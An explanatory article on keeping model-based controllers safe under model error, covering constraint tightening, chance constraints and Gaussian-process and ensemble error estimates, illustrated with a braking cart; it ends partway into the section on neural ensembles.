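# Turning Model Uncertainty into Safe Control: Confidence Sets, Ensembles and Constraint Tightening

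## What a safety margin against model error is

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly chooses actions for a physical system, such as a robot, a car or a chemical plant. Many controllers use a mathematical model of the system to predict where each possible course of action would lead, then take the one with the best predicted result that breaks no limit. No model is exactly right, so a plan that comes close to a limit in the prediction may cross it in reality. Engineers therefore make the controller plan against a stricter limit than the real one, and the distance between the two limits is the safety margin. The margin must be thick enough to keep a robot from hitting things but thin enough to let it move freely. The right thickness depends on how wrong the model can be, which has to be estimated, usually from data about the system's past behaviour.

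### Planning with a model

The state of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment: for a vehicle on a straight track, its position and its speed. The action (control engineers also say "input") is whatever the controller can set, such as the force on the brakes. A dynamics model is a rule that takes the present state and action and returns the next state. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of the field, write it as

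xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ),

where k counts time steps, x is the state, u the action and w a random disturbance such as a gust of wind. A constraint is a condition that states or actions must meet: the car stays in its lane, the motor never draws more current than it can take. A cost function scores how well a course of action does the job, in seconds or litres of fuel or whatever matters.

Model predictive control (MPC) joins these in a loop. The controller measures the state, then searches for the sequence of actions over the next N steps that has the lowest predicted cost while keeping all predicted states and actions within the constraints. It applies the first action, discards the rest, and repeats the process. Mesbah, Wabersich and colleagues, in *Fusion of Machine Learning and MPC under Uncertainty*, identify applying only the first action as the key idea of the method. By the next step,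 a new measurement has shown where the system actually went, so the old plan's remaining actions are based on outdated information.

Replanning gives some protection against a wrong model, since each measurement corrects the last forecast. Mesbah and colleagues add that it may not be enough when the error is large. It can also fail with a modest error if the plan leaves no safety margin.

### A cart, a wall and uncertain brakes

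Suppose a cart rolls at 10 m/s towards a wall 10 m away. Full braking slows it by b m/s every second. From speed v, the cart takes v/b seconds to stop and averages v/2 over that time, so it covers v²/(2b) metres. At 10 m/s, it needs 10 m to stop if b = 5 m/s², and 12.5 m if b = 4 m/s².

Now suppose the controller's model has b = 5, but the worn brakes achieve only 4. The best plan in the model is to brake fully at once and stop just at the wall. The real cart needs 2.5 m more than it has. A tenth of a second into the stop, the controller can measure that the speed has fallen less than predicted, but the brakes are already fully on, so it has no better action. The plan had to allow for weak brakes before the cart got this close to the wall at this speed.

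Solving the formula for speed gives √(2b·10) as the highest speed from which the cart can still stop in 10 m. This is 10 m/s for b = 5 and 8.94 m/s for b = 4. If we know only that b lies between 4 and 5, the cart must be going no faster than 8.94 m/s at 10 m from the wall to guarantee that it doesn't hit it. Planning for b = 4 is constraint tightening, because the planner uses a stricter limit than a correct model with b = 5 would allow. The margin is the difference between the two speeds, 1.06 m/s. If b is actually 5, the cart went slower than it needed to. Margin beyond what the true system needs is called conservatism.

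### Which uncertainty data can remove

Nobody can say exactly where the cart will stop, for two reasons. First, the brakes have a definite strength, but nobody has measured it. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data about the system would reduce. Second, even if the strength were known, grit on the floor or a draught through the hall would make each stop a little different. This is aleatoric uncertainty, randomness in the system itself, which more data would not remove.

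*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but only the second can be looked up. The paper also reports an argument, common among Bayesian statisticians, that the distinction may be irrelevant to someone who has to decide right now. Likewise, if the cart must brake immediately, its margin has to cover both weak brakes and gritty floors.

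The distinction matters when the controller can wait or act to learn. A cart that makes one test stop far from the wall can measure b and come back with a smaller margin, but it still needs some margin for the grit on the floor, which test stops don't remove. Srinivasan, Panse and Chou (2026) make the same point about robots in *Planning to Learn*. Standard worst-case control plans for the worst value of every uncertainty, as if none could be reduced. They consider this appropriate for noise but needlessly cautious for uncertainties such as mass, friction, wind or motor damage, which a robot can learn about as it moves.

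Mesbah and colleagues distinguish two sources of epistemic uncertainty about a dynamics model. Parametric uncertainty is about the value of a constant, such as b, in a formula of the right form, while structural uncertainty is about the form itself. Constant deceleration may be the wrong description if the brakes fade as they heat up, and then no single value of b is correct. A range from 4 to 5 guards against fading brakes only if the deceleration stays within that range throughout the stop.

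The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that an observer who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so what looks like randomness is missing knowledge. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) argues more generally that the split often depends on the chosen class of models, with exceptions such as radioactive decay, where physical law itself makes the outcome random. Uncertainty called "irreducible" is therefore usually irreducible only with the current sensors and kind of model. If the cart had a sensor for grit, for example, the model could predict part of the scatter in its stopping distance.

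Young (2026) raises a harder objection in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Young constructs a case with one hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. All the training data come from a first situation, where the labels are coin flips unrelated to the bit. The task is to predict the label in a second situation, where it equals the bit. The uncertainty in this prediction comes entirely from not knowing the bit, so a single sample from the second situation removes it, but no number of samples from the first reduces it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data from a different situation can remove.

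The construction is extreme, since real data are seldom completely uninformative about a neighbouring situation. Young also treats the milder case in which a small share η of the samples comes from the second situation. The uncertainty then shrinks, but the number of samples needed grows as 1/η. A thousand stops on dry concrete may determine b there to two decimals and leave b on a wet ramp about as uncertain as before, so they justify a thinner margin for the controller on dry concrete but not on the wet ramp.

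### Subtracting the error from the limit

Planning for the weakest brakes works because the cart has only one uncertain number and it is obvious which end of its range is dangerous. Most systems have many uncertain numbers and no obvious worst case. The general method is to plan with the best available model and tighten the limits instead.

Let A be the set of allowed values and E the set of errors that the prediction may have. The tightened set contains the points that stay inside A whichever error from E is added to them:

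A ⊖ E = {a : a + e ∈ A for every e ∈ E}.

Control engineers call this the Pontryagin difference, and both Brunke and colleagues and *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (2026) use it to build their tightened constraints. In one dimension, it shortens the allowed interval. If that interval is [0, 10] and the error can be anywhere in [−1, 1], the tightened interval is [1, 9]. If the error can only be positive, say in [0, 2], only the upper end moves and the result is [0, 8].

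The cart is an example of that last case. Position is measured from the point where braking starts, so the wall is at 10 m, and the model still uses b = 5. Brakes with b = 4 need a quarter more distance than this model predicts, so if the predicted stop is within 8 m, the real stop is at most 2 m further on. The tightened limit is [0, 10] ⊖ [0, 2] = [0, 8], and the planner has to find a stop within 8 m. With b = 5, the highest speed that allows this is √(2·5·8) = 8.94 m/s. This is the same speed as before, so moving the wall 2 m closer gives the same margin as assuming weaker brakes.

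*Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2011) lists some practical properties of the operation. A ⊖ E and E ⊖ A are generally different sets, so the order matters. The result can also be empty. If A = [0, 10] and E = [−6, 6], a point in A ⊖ E would have to be at least 6 and at most 4, which is impossible. When the tightened set is empty, no plan is safe against every error in E, and the designer needs better data, a better model or a looser requirement.

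*Diffusion Predictive Control with Constraints* (2024) proves in one line that the trimming works for the simplest error set, a ball of radius γ around the predicted state. Write S for the safe states, B for the ball, and ⊕ for the set of all sums of a point from one set and a point from the other. The planner keeps the predicted next state in S ⊖ B. The true next state differs from it by at most γ, so it lies in (S ⊖ B) ⊕ B, which is inside S by the definition of ⊖. The proof assumes that the error never exceeds γ, and only this assumption is open to real doubt. If the cart's brakes are down to 3.5 m/s², the assumption fails and the cart hits the wall, even though its margin was computed correctly.

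### From fixed bounds to learned ones

Robust control, the branch of control theory that deals with worst cases, takes that premise as given. An engineer states a bound on the error in advance and designs one controller to withstand everything within it. In *Theory and computation of disturbance invariant sets for discrete-time linear systems*, Kolmanovsky and Gilbert (1998) assumed nothing about the disturbances except a set that contains them, and used the Pontryagin difference to study regions that no such disturbance can push the system out of. A few years later, *Systems with persistent disturbances* extended the idea to predictive control, with a proof that suitably restricted constraints make the controller robust to bounded disturbances. Tube MPC, now a common form of this approach, plans a trajectory for the undisturbed model and adds a feedback law that keeps the real system inside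 a tube, a sequence of sets around that trajectory. Its planner shrinks the constraints by the width of the tube.

The margin reduces performance. Brunke and colleagues explain that a cautious guess at the error set produces a wide tube, which leads to tight constraints, and the controller then works to avoid a worst case that may never happen.

Aswani and colleagues use two models in their controller. A learned model, updated as measurements arrive, predicts the cost, and a fixed model with a fixed error bound checks the constraints. If learning goes wrong, the system performs badly but stays within its limits. Because the error bound is fixed, though, the margin doesn't shrink as the controller learns.

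Later work computes the margin from data. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, put confidence intervals around trajectories predicted with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns a variance along with each prediction. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) runs the learned model several steps ahead, records its error at each step, and gives each step its own margin. Srinivasan and colleagues also account for future learning. For each candidate trajectory, their planner computes how much parameter uncertainty could remain, in the worst case, after the measurements made along the way, and narrows the later part of the tube accordingly. They applied it to a simulated four-legged robot with 61 state variables and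 8 unknown parameters, and to a small physical drone that learned its own thrust in flight.

Learned bounds, whether worst-case or probabilistic, give safety only under assumptions that somebody has to check. Mesbah and colleagues note that worst-case models are certain to contain the true system if the bound on the disturbances is correct, while probabilistic models are less conservative but mostly need simplifications such as normally distributed noise. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, point out that assuming a hard bound on the noise can also be unrealistic.

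### The order of the work

Designing a safe controller from an uncertain model takes seven steps, and a mistake in the second carries over into the later ones.

1. Set the requirement. The cart never touches the wall, or touches it with no more than a stated probability (a chance constraint).
2. Estimate the error. For the cart this is a range for b, or an ensemble, meaning several models that are each a plausible account of the brakes.
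3. Predict with the error included, so that each future step has a set of possible positions and speeds instead of one.
4. Tighten the constraints by the spread of those sets.
5. Prepare a fallback for the moments when the planner finds no safe plan. A safety filter, which changes a proposed action only when it cannot show the action to be safe, belongs here.
6. Relax the margin as test stops narrow the range for b.
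7. Test the finished controller on carts and floors that played no part in the estimate, and count how often it breaks the real limit.

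## Choosing the safety requirement and the allowed failure probability

The requirement "never touch the wall" does not specify which errors the cart has to withstand or how often it may fail. Engineers usually specify both with one of four formulas. In all of them, S is the set of safe states (for the cart, every position short of the wall) and T is the number of steps in a run.

### Four requirements

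A robust requirement rules out any violation as long as the disturbances stay in a chosen set W, where a wrong brake strength counts as a disturbance:

xₖ ∈ S for every k = 1, …, T and every sequence of disturbances from W.

A chance constraint accepts a small failure probability δ. The engineer can apply it to each step separately,

P(xₖ ∈ S) ≥ 1 − δ for every k = 1, …, T,

or to the run as a whole, which control engineers call a joint chance constraint:

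P(xₖ ∈ S for every k = 1, …, T) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 5%, the whole-run version allows one run in 20 to be unsafe, however many unsafe steps that run contains. The per-step version allows 5% of runs to be unsafe at step 1, a different 5% at step 2, and so on, so in the worst case every 20-step run has an unsafe step.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error, mostly uses a cost budget instead. The designer charges a cost c for unsafe behaviour and limits the expected total to d:

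E[c(x₁, u₁) + … + c(x_T, u_T)] ≤ d.

A decision problem with such a budget is called a constrained Markov decision process. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say it is popular because the safety cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so the usual algorithms can handle both. But a budget allows individual violations. If each unsafe step has a safety cost of 1 and d = 1, a controller can break the limit once in every run and stay within budget. Brunke and colleagues place this kind of requirement on the lowest of their three safety levels, where the controller is only encouraged to respect the limit.

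A small enough budget implies a whole-run guarantee. Any run with a violation has at least one unsafe step, so the probability of a violation is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step, d = 0.05 keeps at least 95% of runs safe. But keeping 95% of runs safe doesn't guarantee that the budget is met. A controller that is unsafe for all 20 steps in 1% of runs, and safe in the rest, has an expected cost of 0.2, four times the budget.

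Discounting weakens the limit that a cost budget places on the failure probability. Many learning methods multiply the cost at step k by γᵏ, with γ slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a collision with cost 1 adds only 0.37 to the total if it happens at step 100, so a budget of 0.05 would allow such a collision in almost 14% of runs. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train directly on the probability of failure over the whole run rather than on a cost.

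### The margin for a single step

A planner can't check a probability as easily as it can check a position, so the chance constraint has to become a tightened limit. Suppose the error in the predicted position is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The plan must stay short of the limit by a margin m that the error exceeds with probability δ. That gives

m = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − δ),

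where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For δ = 5% the multiplier is 1.645. The better-known 1.96 leaves 2.5% in each tail, which is more caution than the cart needs, since stopping too early is harmless. For a state with several components and a limit of the form gᵀx ≤ h, the same formula applies with σ = √(gᵀΣg), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the error.

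Brüdigam (2021) considers two limiting cases of the formula in *(Stochastic) Model Predictive Control*, a tutorial with a worked simulation. At δ = 50% the margin is zero, because a normal error overshoots half the time. As δ approaches zero the margin grows without limit, because a normal error has no largest value, so no finite margin can satisfy a robust requirement against truly Gaussian noise.

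With b = 5, the cart takes 10 m and 2 seconds, or 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, to stop from 10 m/s. If σ is 0.4 m, limiting the chance of overshooting the wall to 5% requires a margin of 0.66 m, so the cart has to start braking 10.66 m from the wall.

### From one step to the whole run

Suppose a controller has exactly a 5% chance of violating a constraint at each of 20 steps. If violations at different steps are independent, the chance of a run with no violations is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If violations always happen together, it is 95%, and if no two ever happen in the same run, it is zero. Grit on the floor disturbs each step roughly independently, while weak brakes push every step of the stop in the same direction, so the chance of a run with no violations depends on which kind of error dominates.

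Averaging the per-step safety probabilities gives a still weaker requirement. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) uses this average in place of the whole-run requirement. The average is easier to train on, but the paper notes that meeting it is necessary but not sufficient for safety. For example, nineteen perfectly safe steps and one certain crash have an average safety probability of 95%. The method therefore adds slack to the constraint to preserve safety up to a chosen horizon.

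The union bound, also called Boole's inequality, is the usual way to get a whole-run guarantee without knowing how the violations are related. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If step k fails with probability at most δₖ, and the δₖ add up to no more than δ, the run fails with probability at most δ. Splitting 5% equally over 20 steps gives 0.25% each, with a Gaussian multiplier of 2.807. This limit is 20 times stricter than allowing 5% at each step, but the margin is only 1.7 times as wide because the tails of a normal distribution thin out quickly.

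For the cart this comes to 1.12 m, which is wasteful because the cart is still metres from the wall in the first second of braking and makes no use of that second's share of the risk. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) instead assigns δ where it helps most, an idea it calls risk allocation and traces to work by Ono and Williams in 2008. The shares must still add up to at most δ, but the optimiser can otherwise choose them freely.

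*Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control with Equivalence to Stochastic MPC* (2023) describes one way to find a good split. The algorithm fixes a split, solves the planning problem, and checks which tightened limits the plan reaches. It then reassigns risk accordingly and solves again, repeating until the plan's objective value stops changing.

If σ is 0.4 m at every step, the cart needs a margin of about 0.83 m. The last step then gets a risk of 1.9%, and the four steps before it, going backwards, get 1.6%, 1.0%, 0.4% and 0.1%. Earlier steps need almost none.

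Even this is more than the cart needs. The cart doesn't roll backwards, so if it is past the limit at step 18 it is still past it at steps 19 and 20, and the union bound counts one failure three times. A run is safe exactly when the final position is safe, so the 0.66 m for the last step alone covers the whole run. *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF* (2020), on the operation of electricity grids, also finds the union bound (Boole's inequality) conservative. This holds under both equal and optimal splits, because both ignore the probability that several limits fail together. The union bound is safe but often loose, so it helps to look first for structure like the cart's, where one limit implies the others.

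### When only the mean and variance are known

The 1.645 depends on the error being normal. If an engineer trusts only its mean and variance, Cantelli's inequality still gives a margin. For an error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the probability of reaching m or more is at most σ²/(σ² + m²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

m = σ · √((1 − δ)/δ),

which at 5% is √19 = 4.36 standard deviations.

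| Allowed violation at one step | Gaussian multiplier | Cantelli multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 4.36 |
| 1% | 2.326 | 9.95 |
| 0.25% | 2.807 | 19.97 |

The Cantelli multiplier grows roughly as 1/√δ, so splitting the risk over many steps makes the margin much larger. The cart's margin would be 1.74 m for the last step alone and 8 m with the equal split.

Capone, Brüdigam and Hirche (2023), in *Online Constraint Tightening in Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, call bounds of this type coarse for most distributions. The Cantelli margin is coarse, but nobody can shrink it without knowing more about the error than its mean and variance. *Stability for Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2014) relies on a theorem that the constraint with this margin holds exactly when the chance constraint holds for every distribution with that mean and variance. In the worst case,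 5% of stops overshoot by 4.36σ and the other 95% fall short by 0.23σ. The error then has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the overshoots just reach the limit. Brakes that usually work and occasionally slip would behave somewhat like this.

In practice, the mean and variance are estimates too. *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* (2026) adds a margin proportional to ρ/√δ, where ρ measures how far the true mean and variance may be from the estimates. At δ = 5%, the factor multiplying ρ is 4.47. When ρ is zero, only the Cantelli margin remains. Learned models have their own scaling factors, which are best discussed with the methods for estimating model error.

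### What the probability ranges over

"Safe with probability 95%" can describe quite different situations, depending on what is random. Imagine a factory with 20 carts.

If each cart's brake strength is known and only the grit varies, the probability is over noise. Every stop is a new random draw of the grit, and each cart fails in about one run in 20.

Now suppose that the brakes are the unknown and the grit is negligible. The engineers make some test stops with each cart and compute a lower limit for b, using a method that gives a correct limit for 95% of possible data sets. Here b is fixed and the test results are random. About 19 of the carts never hit the wall. The remaining cart had misleading test stops, and it may hit the wall every time it brakes at the last permitted moment.

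A Bayesian engineer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible values of b, and updates it with the test results. This treats the data as fixed and b as random. Scampicchio and colleagues call the resulting ranges credible regions, and list them separately from frequentist bounds and from conformal prediction, which doesn't assume a form for the distribution. If the prior matches how brakes vary from cart to cart, about 19 carts in 20 are again safe. Otherwise, the 95% describes the engineer's belief, and the actual share of safe carts may be quite different.

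In practice, guarantees often combine these probabilities. Suppose the estimate of b is good for 95% of data sets, and 95% of runs are safe when it is good. The overall failure probability can then be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75%. To stay below 5% overall, the engineer could allow 2.5% for each source of failure.

Mestres and colleagues use two probabilities. δ is the allowed probability of a collision in a run, and δ̄ is the probability that the trial runs behind one training update give a bad estimate. By the union bound, the guarantee holds over K updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄. Keeping that at 95% over 1,000 updates requires δ̄ = 0.005%, which is practical because the number of trial runs per update grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ̄. Even when the estimates are good, the collision probability may exceed δ by a small error term, so the designer has to set δ below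 the required limit. They trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone this way, though they say some of the theory's assumptions didn't hold in the version they ran on the robots.

### Robust or probabilistic

The main reason to prefer a robust requirement is that small probabilities add up over a system's working life. A cart that makes 50 runs a day at δ = 5% hits the wall two or three times a day. If the factory accepts one collision in ten years of 250 working days each, or 125,000 runs, δ has to be 0.0008%. Brüdigam (2022), in *Safety and Efficiency in Model Predictive Control for Systems with Uncertainty*, considers chance constraints unsuitable for safety-critical uses because they permit a small probability of violation.

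Somebody has to choose the disturbance set W. Farina, Giulioni and colleagues (2014), in *An MPC approach to output-feedback control of stochastic linear discrete-time systems*, point out that when the noise is unbounded, the problem can be feasible only with probabilistic constraints. An engineer who cuts the noise off at five standard deviations is also choosing a failure probability, but leaves it unstated.

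Probabilistic requirements make most sense where a violation does little harm. Capone and colleagues give building climate control, process control and power systems as examples. In an office, half a degree of excess warmth for an hour hurts nobody, while planning for the worst imaginable weather would waste energy all year.

The benefit, however, depends on knowing the tail of the error distribution, where data are scarcest. At δ = 0.0008% the cart's margin is 1.73 m if the error is Gaussian and 141 m by Cantelli's inequality, and a few dozen test stops cannot show which figure is closer to the truth. A chance constraint also lets the optimiser accept failures up to the allowed probability. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) warns that even the optimal policy may sometimes have to violate the limit on purpose. Once a run has failed, a whole-run constraint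 places no further restriction on the controller during that run.

A probabilistic margin can be larger than a robust one. Farina and colleagues compare the two on a simple system in which 90% of the error carries over to the next step and fresh noise is uniform between −w and w. The robust margin, which covers the worst case, is 10w. The Cantelli margin is about 5.8w at δ = 5%, but it exceeds the robust margin when δ is below 1.7%, and at 0.25% it is about 26w. An engineer who has a credible bound on the noise and needs a small δ is therefore better off with the robust requirement, unless they also know the shape of the distribution.

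A controller can also combine the two. Brüdigam adds a backup planner to a chance-constrained controller to override any action that would lead to an unsafe state. Another of his designs applies robust constraints to the next few steps of the plan and chance constraints to later steps, which the controller will revise before reaching them.

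## Estimating how wrong the model may be

The margins in the previous section were based on a given error size, such as a standard deviation of 0.4 m or a set W of possible disturbances. In practice, an engineer has to estimate the error from tests. Gaussian process regression does this by returning a mean and a variance for an unknown function. An ensemble compares the predictions of several neural networks, and set membership keeps every model that fits the data. Split conformal calibration measures the errors in any model's predictions on data held back from training.

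From here on, the cart's brake strength may depend on speed, since brakes heat up more in a fast stop. The unknown is then a function f(v), the deceleration at speed v, instead of the single number b.

### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before any test, the engineer chooses a prior mean m(z), which is the best guess of the function's value at input z, and a kernel k(z, z′), which is the covariance between its values at z and z′. Scampicchio and colleagues give the squared-exponential kernel as the customary choice:

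k(z, z′) = λ · exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2η).

λ is the variance of the guess at any one input, and η controls how far apart two inputs must be before the value at one reveals little about the value at the other.

Now suppose N tests at inputs z₁, …, z_N give measurements y₁, …, y_N with noise of variance σ_w². Let K be the N × N matrix of kernel values between tested inputs, and k(z) the list of kernel values between each tested input and a new input z. Conditioning the normal distribution on the measurements gives the posterior mean and variance at z:

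μ(z) = m(z) + k(z)ᵀ (K + σ_w² I)⁻¹ (y − m),

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + σ_w² I)⁻¹ k(z),

where y − m lists the differences between the measurements and the prior mean. This σ² is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. To predict a new measurement, the engineer adds the noise variance σ_w².

In the cart example, suppose the prior mean is 4.5 m/s² at every speed, the prior standard deviation is 0.5, the noise has standard deviation 0.25, and √η = 1.7 m/s. One test at 10 m/s measures 4.1. With a single test, K + σ_w² is the number 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.3125. At 10 m/s, the mean therefore moves 0.25/0.3125 = 80% of the way to the measurement, to 4.18, and the standard deviation falls to 0.22. The kernel value between 8 and 10 m/s is half as large, so at 8 m/s the mean moves 40% of the way, to 4.34, and the standard deviation falls to 0.45. At 2 m/s, the mean and standard deviation stay at 4.5 and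 0.5, because a test at 10 m/s gives almost no information about that speed.

The variance formula doesn't contain y, so a surprising measurement shifts the mean but doesn't change σ unless the engineer refits λ, η and σ_w². Engineers usually fit these by picking the values that make the data most probable. Scampicchio and colleagues warn that this optimisation can get stuck in local optima and return unreliable values. If the fitted η is too large, σ will be too small between the tested speeds.

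The other practical problem is computing time. Inverting an N × N matrix takes a number of operations proportional to N³, so ten times as many tests take a thousand times as long. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) replaces the kernel with one built from a finite number of fixed functions, and adds a term to the error bound to account for the approximation error.

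### A bound for every input at once

If the prior is right, μ(z) ± 1.96σ(z) contains f(z) with 95% probability at any one input chosen in advance. But a planner compares many actions and picks those with the best predictions, and some predictions look good only because the model is wrong. The bound therefore has to hold at all inputs simultaneously.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a bound of this kind that goes back to a 2017 theorem by Chowdhury and Gopalan. With probability at least 1 − δ,

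|μ(z) − f(z)| ≤ β σ(z), with β = B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(d/δ))),

for every input z, every one of the d components of the state, and after every round of data collection. This is a frequentist guarantee, so the probability is over the noise in the data.

B limits how far f may differ from the prior mean m by bounding the norm of f − m in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of sums of kernel-shaped bumps and the limits of such sums. The norm grows with the height of the function. Since |f(z) − m(z)| ≤ B√k(z, z), B = 1 keeps the cart's deceleration within 0.5 of 4.5, which is the range from 4 to 5 used earlier. The norm also grows with steepness, so B = 1 rules out some functions that stay within this range. If the deceleration is 5 at 10 m/s and 4 at 8 m/s, the norm is at least 2, and if it drops by the same amount within 1 m/s, the norm is at least 3.5.

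The number γ is the maximum information gain and is unrelated to the discount factor of the previous section. It is the largest value of ½ ln det(I + K/σ_w²) over all possible placements of a given number of measurements, and it indicates how much those measurements could reduce the uncertainty about the function. One test of the cart contributes ½ ln(1 + 0.25/0.0625) = 0.80. A hundred tests would contribute 80 if the speeds were all unrelated, but only 3.0 if they were all the same. A smooth kernel relates nearby speeds, so γ lies between these extremes.

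With B = 1, γ = 20, d = 1 and δ = 0.05,

β = 1 + √(2 · (20 + 1 + 3.0)) ≈ 7.9.

After a hundred tests at 10 m/s, σ at that speed is 0.025 m/s², so f(10) is within 0.20 m/s² of the estimate. A bound of two standard deviations would have been 0.05 m/s².

Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, show where a controller uses such a bound. They plan with a simple linear model and require a set that contains the model's error, at all states and actions, with a stated probability. For a cart model with constant deceleration 4.5, the error at speed v is at most |μ(v) − 4.5| + βσ(v). The largest value of this bound over all speeds gives a single error set, which the planner can use to tighten its limits. This is simple but wasteful, because the least-tested speed determines the margin at every speed.

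The Bayesian and frequentist interpretations of σ(z) rest on incompatible assumptions. Scampicchio and colleagues point out that a function drawn at random from a Gaussian process lies outside the corresponding RKHS with probability one, so no finite B would hold for it. An engineer can use credible regions if they believe the prior, or the β bound if they believe B is finite. The formulas for μ and σ are the same in both cases, so it is easy to overlook that the guarantees differ.

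### The values of β in practice

Few implementations use the β from the theorem. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) lists published work that sets β to 2, 3 or 4 because the theoretical value made the algorithms too cautious. The paper studies SafeOpt, which tunes a system by trial and error but tries only settings that it can show to be safe. A fixed β removes the proof of safety, and the paper measures the possible practical effects.

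In the first experiment, the researchers generated 100 random functions with RKHS norm 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With β = 2, the band μ ± βσ failed to contain the whole function in 27% of cases on average. The failure rate had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions, so the band must have failed almost always for some functions and almost never for others. Success with β = 2 on one system is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

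They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function:

| Choice of β | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Computed with the true norm, δ = 1% | 0 |
| Computed with a norm of 2.5, which was too low | 1,338 |

The last row is more worrying. An engineer who computes β from the theorem but guesses too low a value for B still gets violations in 13% of runs, although the stated limit was 1%.

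Measurements alone can't determine B, because the function may have a narrow spike between two tested inputs. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reviews the known formulas for the RKHS norm and finds that numerical methods based on them generally yield lower bounds, whereas a safety guarantee requires an upper bound. Choosing a huge B as a precaution doesn't work well either, because the band becomes so wide that the algorithm can't show any new setting to be safe and stops exploring.

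Some recent work tries to estimate B anyway. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) computes an over-estimate from data and proves that it exceeds the true norm with a stated probability. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) covers functions that can be evaluated safely and without noise. Its method is suitable for approximating an existing controller with a faster one, but not for testing real brakes. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on a numerical value for B.

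### Tighter Gaussian process bounds

Part of the caution in β = 7.9 comes from the proof and not from the data. The number γ assumes the most informative possible tests, even if the actual tests were less informative. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* recommends a version that follows from a 2013 thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori and uses the actual tests. If the noise level in the model is correct, it reads

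β = B + √(ln det(I + K/σ_w²) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

For a hundred cart tests at the same speed, the determinant is 401 and β is 4.5 instead of 7.9. The smaller β reduces the bound on f(10) from 0.20 to 0.11 m/s² without more tests or assumptions.

The bound βσ(z) is also wasteful because it multiplies the whole uncertainty by a factor that includes the noise. At 2 m/s, where the cart has no tests, σ is still 0.5, so β = 7.9 allows an error of almost 4 m/s². But the prior mean uses no measurements, so noise can't affect it, and B = 1 already guarantees that it is within 0.5 m/s² of the truth.

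*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk et al., 2026) therefore bounds the two sources of error separately. After the single test at 10 m/s, the estimate at that speed is 20% prior mean and 80% measurement. The prior mean is wrong by at most 0.5, so it contributes at most 0.1 to the error. The measurement contributes 80% of its noise, and only this part needs a factor to make the bound hold at all inputs. The paper obtains that factor by covering the input range with a fine grid, applying the union bound to the grid points, and adding a small term for the gaps between them. For noise with light tails, the factor grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of grid points. If the engineer knows only the variance of the noise, the factor grows with the square root of the number of grid points, for the same reason that the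 Cantelli multiplier in the previous section became so large.

Teutsch and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated system with one state variable, counting the states at which a controller could find an action that met the tightened constraint. With up to 1,000 data points, the bound from the 2013 thesis gave the lowest count. A bound that Fiedler and colleagues published in 2021 did better than the new one by less than 1.1% when data were few, but worse as data accumulated. With 1,000 points, the new bound brought the controller's objective value close to that of a controller with a perfect model. Teutsch and colleagues gave every method a value for B and a kernel, so the comparison shows how much a better bound can reduce caution when these are right, but not how to choose them.

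### Neural ensembles

Gaussian processes become impractical for systems with many variables and large data sets. Many researchers instead train several neural networks on the same data, each starting from different random weights. In a probabilistic ensemble, each network outputs a mean μₑ(z) and a variance sₑ²(z) for the next state. The average of the variances estimates the noise, and the variance of the means estimates the epistemic uncertainty. Their sum is the total variance of the ensemble's prediction.

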